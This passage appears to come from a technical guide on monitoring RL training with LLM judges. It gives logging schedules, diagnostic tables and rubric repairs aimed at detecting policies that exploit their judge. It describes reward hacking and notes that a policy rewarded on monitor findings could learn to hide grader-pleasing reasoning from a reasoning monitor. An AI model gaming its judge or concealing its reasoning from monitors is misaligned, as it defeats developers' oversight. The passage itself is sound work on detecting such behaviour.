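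In maths, the judge has to see the reasoning steps to learn to find faulty ones. For stories, a separate monitor can read a sample of the reasoning for signs that the policy is writing to please the judge, such as remarks about what a grader will like. The monitor's findings shouldn't affect the reward, because the policy could then learn to leave such remarks out.

### What to log, and how often

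Before training, the developer should set aside about 300 open-ended prompts, save the starting model's answers to them, and keep a frozen copy of the starting judge. Win rates within a group lack an outside comparison, which the saved answers provide.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a suitable routine for automatic checks. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to prompts unlike those used in training. The log records the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met, and the reward on the training task. The schedule below extends this routine to a self-critique run. Its intervals are a starting point, and a run that changes quickly between checks needs shorter ones.

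| Measurement | Method | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against saved answers | The self-judge and an unrelated judge compare the same pairs in both orders, with and without the rubric | 20–25 steps |
| Agreement between judges | Both judges rank the policy's current answers to the same prompt | 20–25 steps |
| Accuracy on checked tasks | Balanced accuracy on new right and wrong answers, before the judge trains on them | 20–25 steps and after each judge update |
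| Human preference | Readers compare current and saved answers without knowing which is which | 200 steps, and after any warning |
| Length and variety | Average length, similarity of answers to one prompt, and frequency of common openings and endings | Every step |
| Distance from the start | KL divergence from the original model, not from a reference that moves | 20–25 steps |
| Criteria without contrast | Share that all answers pass and share that all fail | Every step |

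With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. A 2-point drop at one check could easily be noise, but a decline over three or four checks deserves attention.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer an additional signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probability the policy assigns to the same answers without the rubric. This gap closes as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. They used detailed rubrics for each prompt, and the signal would probably be weaker with a few general rules like K2's.

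### What each pattern suggests

| Pattern | Likely fault | First change |
|---|---|---|
| The self-judge's win rate rises while the unrelated judge's stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting the self-judge | Stop, read the winning answers and return to a checkpoint from before the split |
| Both judges' win rates rise but human readers see no improvement | Language models share a bias | Train the judge on human preferences and give judged prompts less weight |
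| Judges with the rubric prefer the new answers, but judges without it don't | The rubric omits something important | Add the missing criteria |
| Verdicts often change with the order of the answers or on a second vote | Random error or position bias | Use both orders, take more votes and treat close pairs as ties |
| Accuracy on new checked answers falls | The judge has changed for the worse or lacks new mistakes to learn from | Restore an earlier judge and add harder problems |
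| Accuracy on checked answers holds, but agreement with readers on stories falls | A bias that checked tasks don't reveal | Add human labels for stories |
| Answers grow longer and win mainly against shorter ones | The judge prefers length | Lower the length limit and compare answers of similar length |
| Stories become more alike while the KL divergence rises | A taste for typical answers, or too little randomness in sampling | Test the judge on equally good pairs and raise the sampling temperature |

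Agreement between judges can fall even when the judge hasn't changed, because the policy's four stories have become almost equally good and are therefore harder to rank. To check, the developer can have the current judge rank pairs of the saved answers again. If its verdicts differ from the earlier ones, the judge has changed; otherwise, the cause is more likely to lie in the new answers.

*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing rubrics before training, because most remedies act during training and leave the defects in place. *Rubric Dropout*, for example, omits a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. One simple repair is to split compound criteria, since a third of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues examined went to answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

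Repairing a rubric before training may not be enough. Fan and Yoon revised the wording and weights of their criteria as the policy's mistakes changed, and accepted a new wording only if it kept the original meaning and agreed better with a reference panel. When they trained a new policy with the final rubric from the start, it achieved only 5% of the full method's gain on one medical benchmark and 21% on another. Each result comes from one run, and the full method also changed the reward in other ways, but the results suggest that a rubric should be revised as the policy changes.

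Correcting the judge doesn't automatically correct the policy. If every story ends solemnly, a judge corrected to penalize solemn endings will lower all the scores equally, and the advantages won't change. The developer can return to a checkpoint at which some stories still ended differently, so that the judge can score those endings higher. If no such checkpoint exists, the developer can ask for a plain ending in some prompts, as in *RuACT*'s remedy for criteria that every answer fails, and train the policy to write such endings without being asked.
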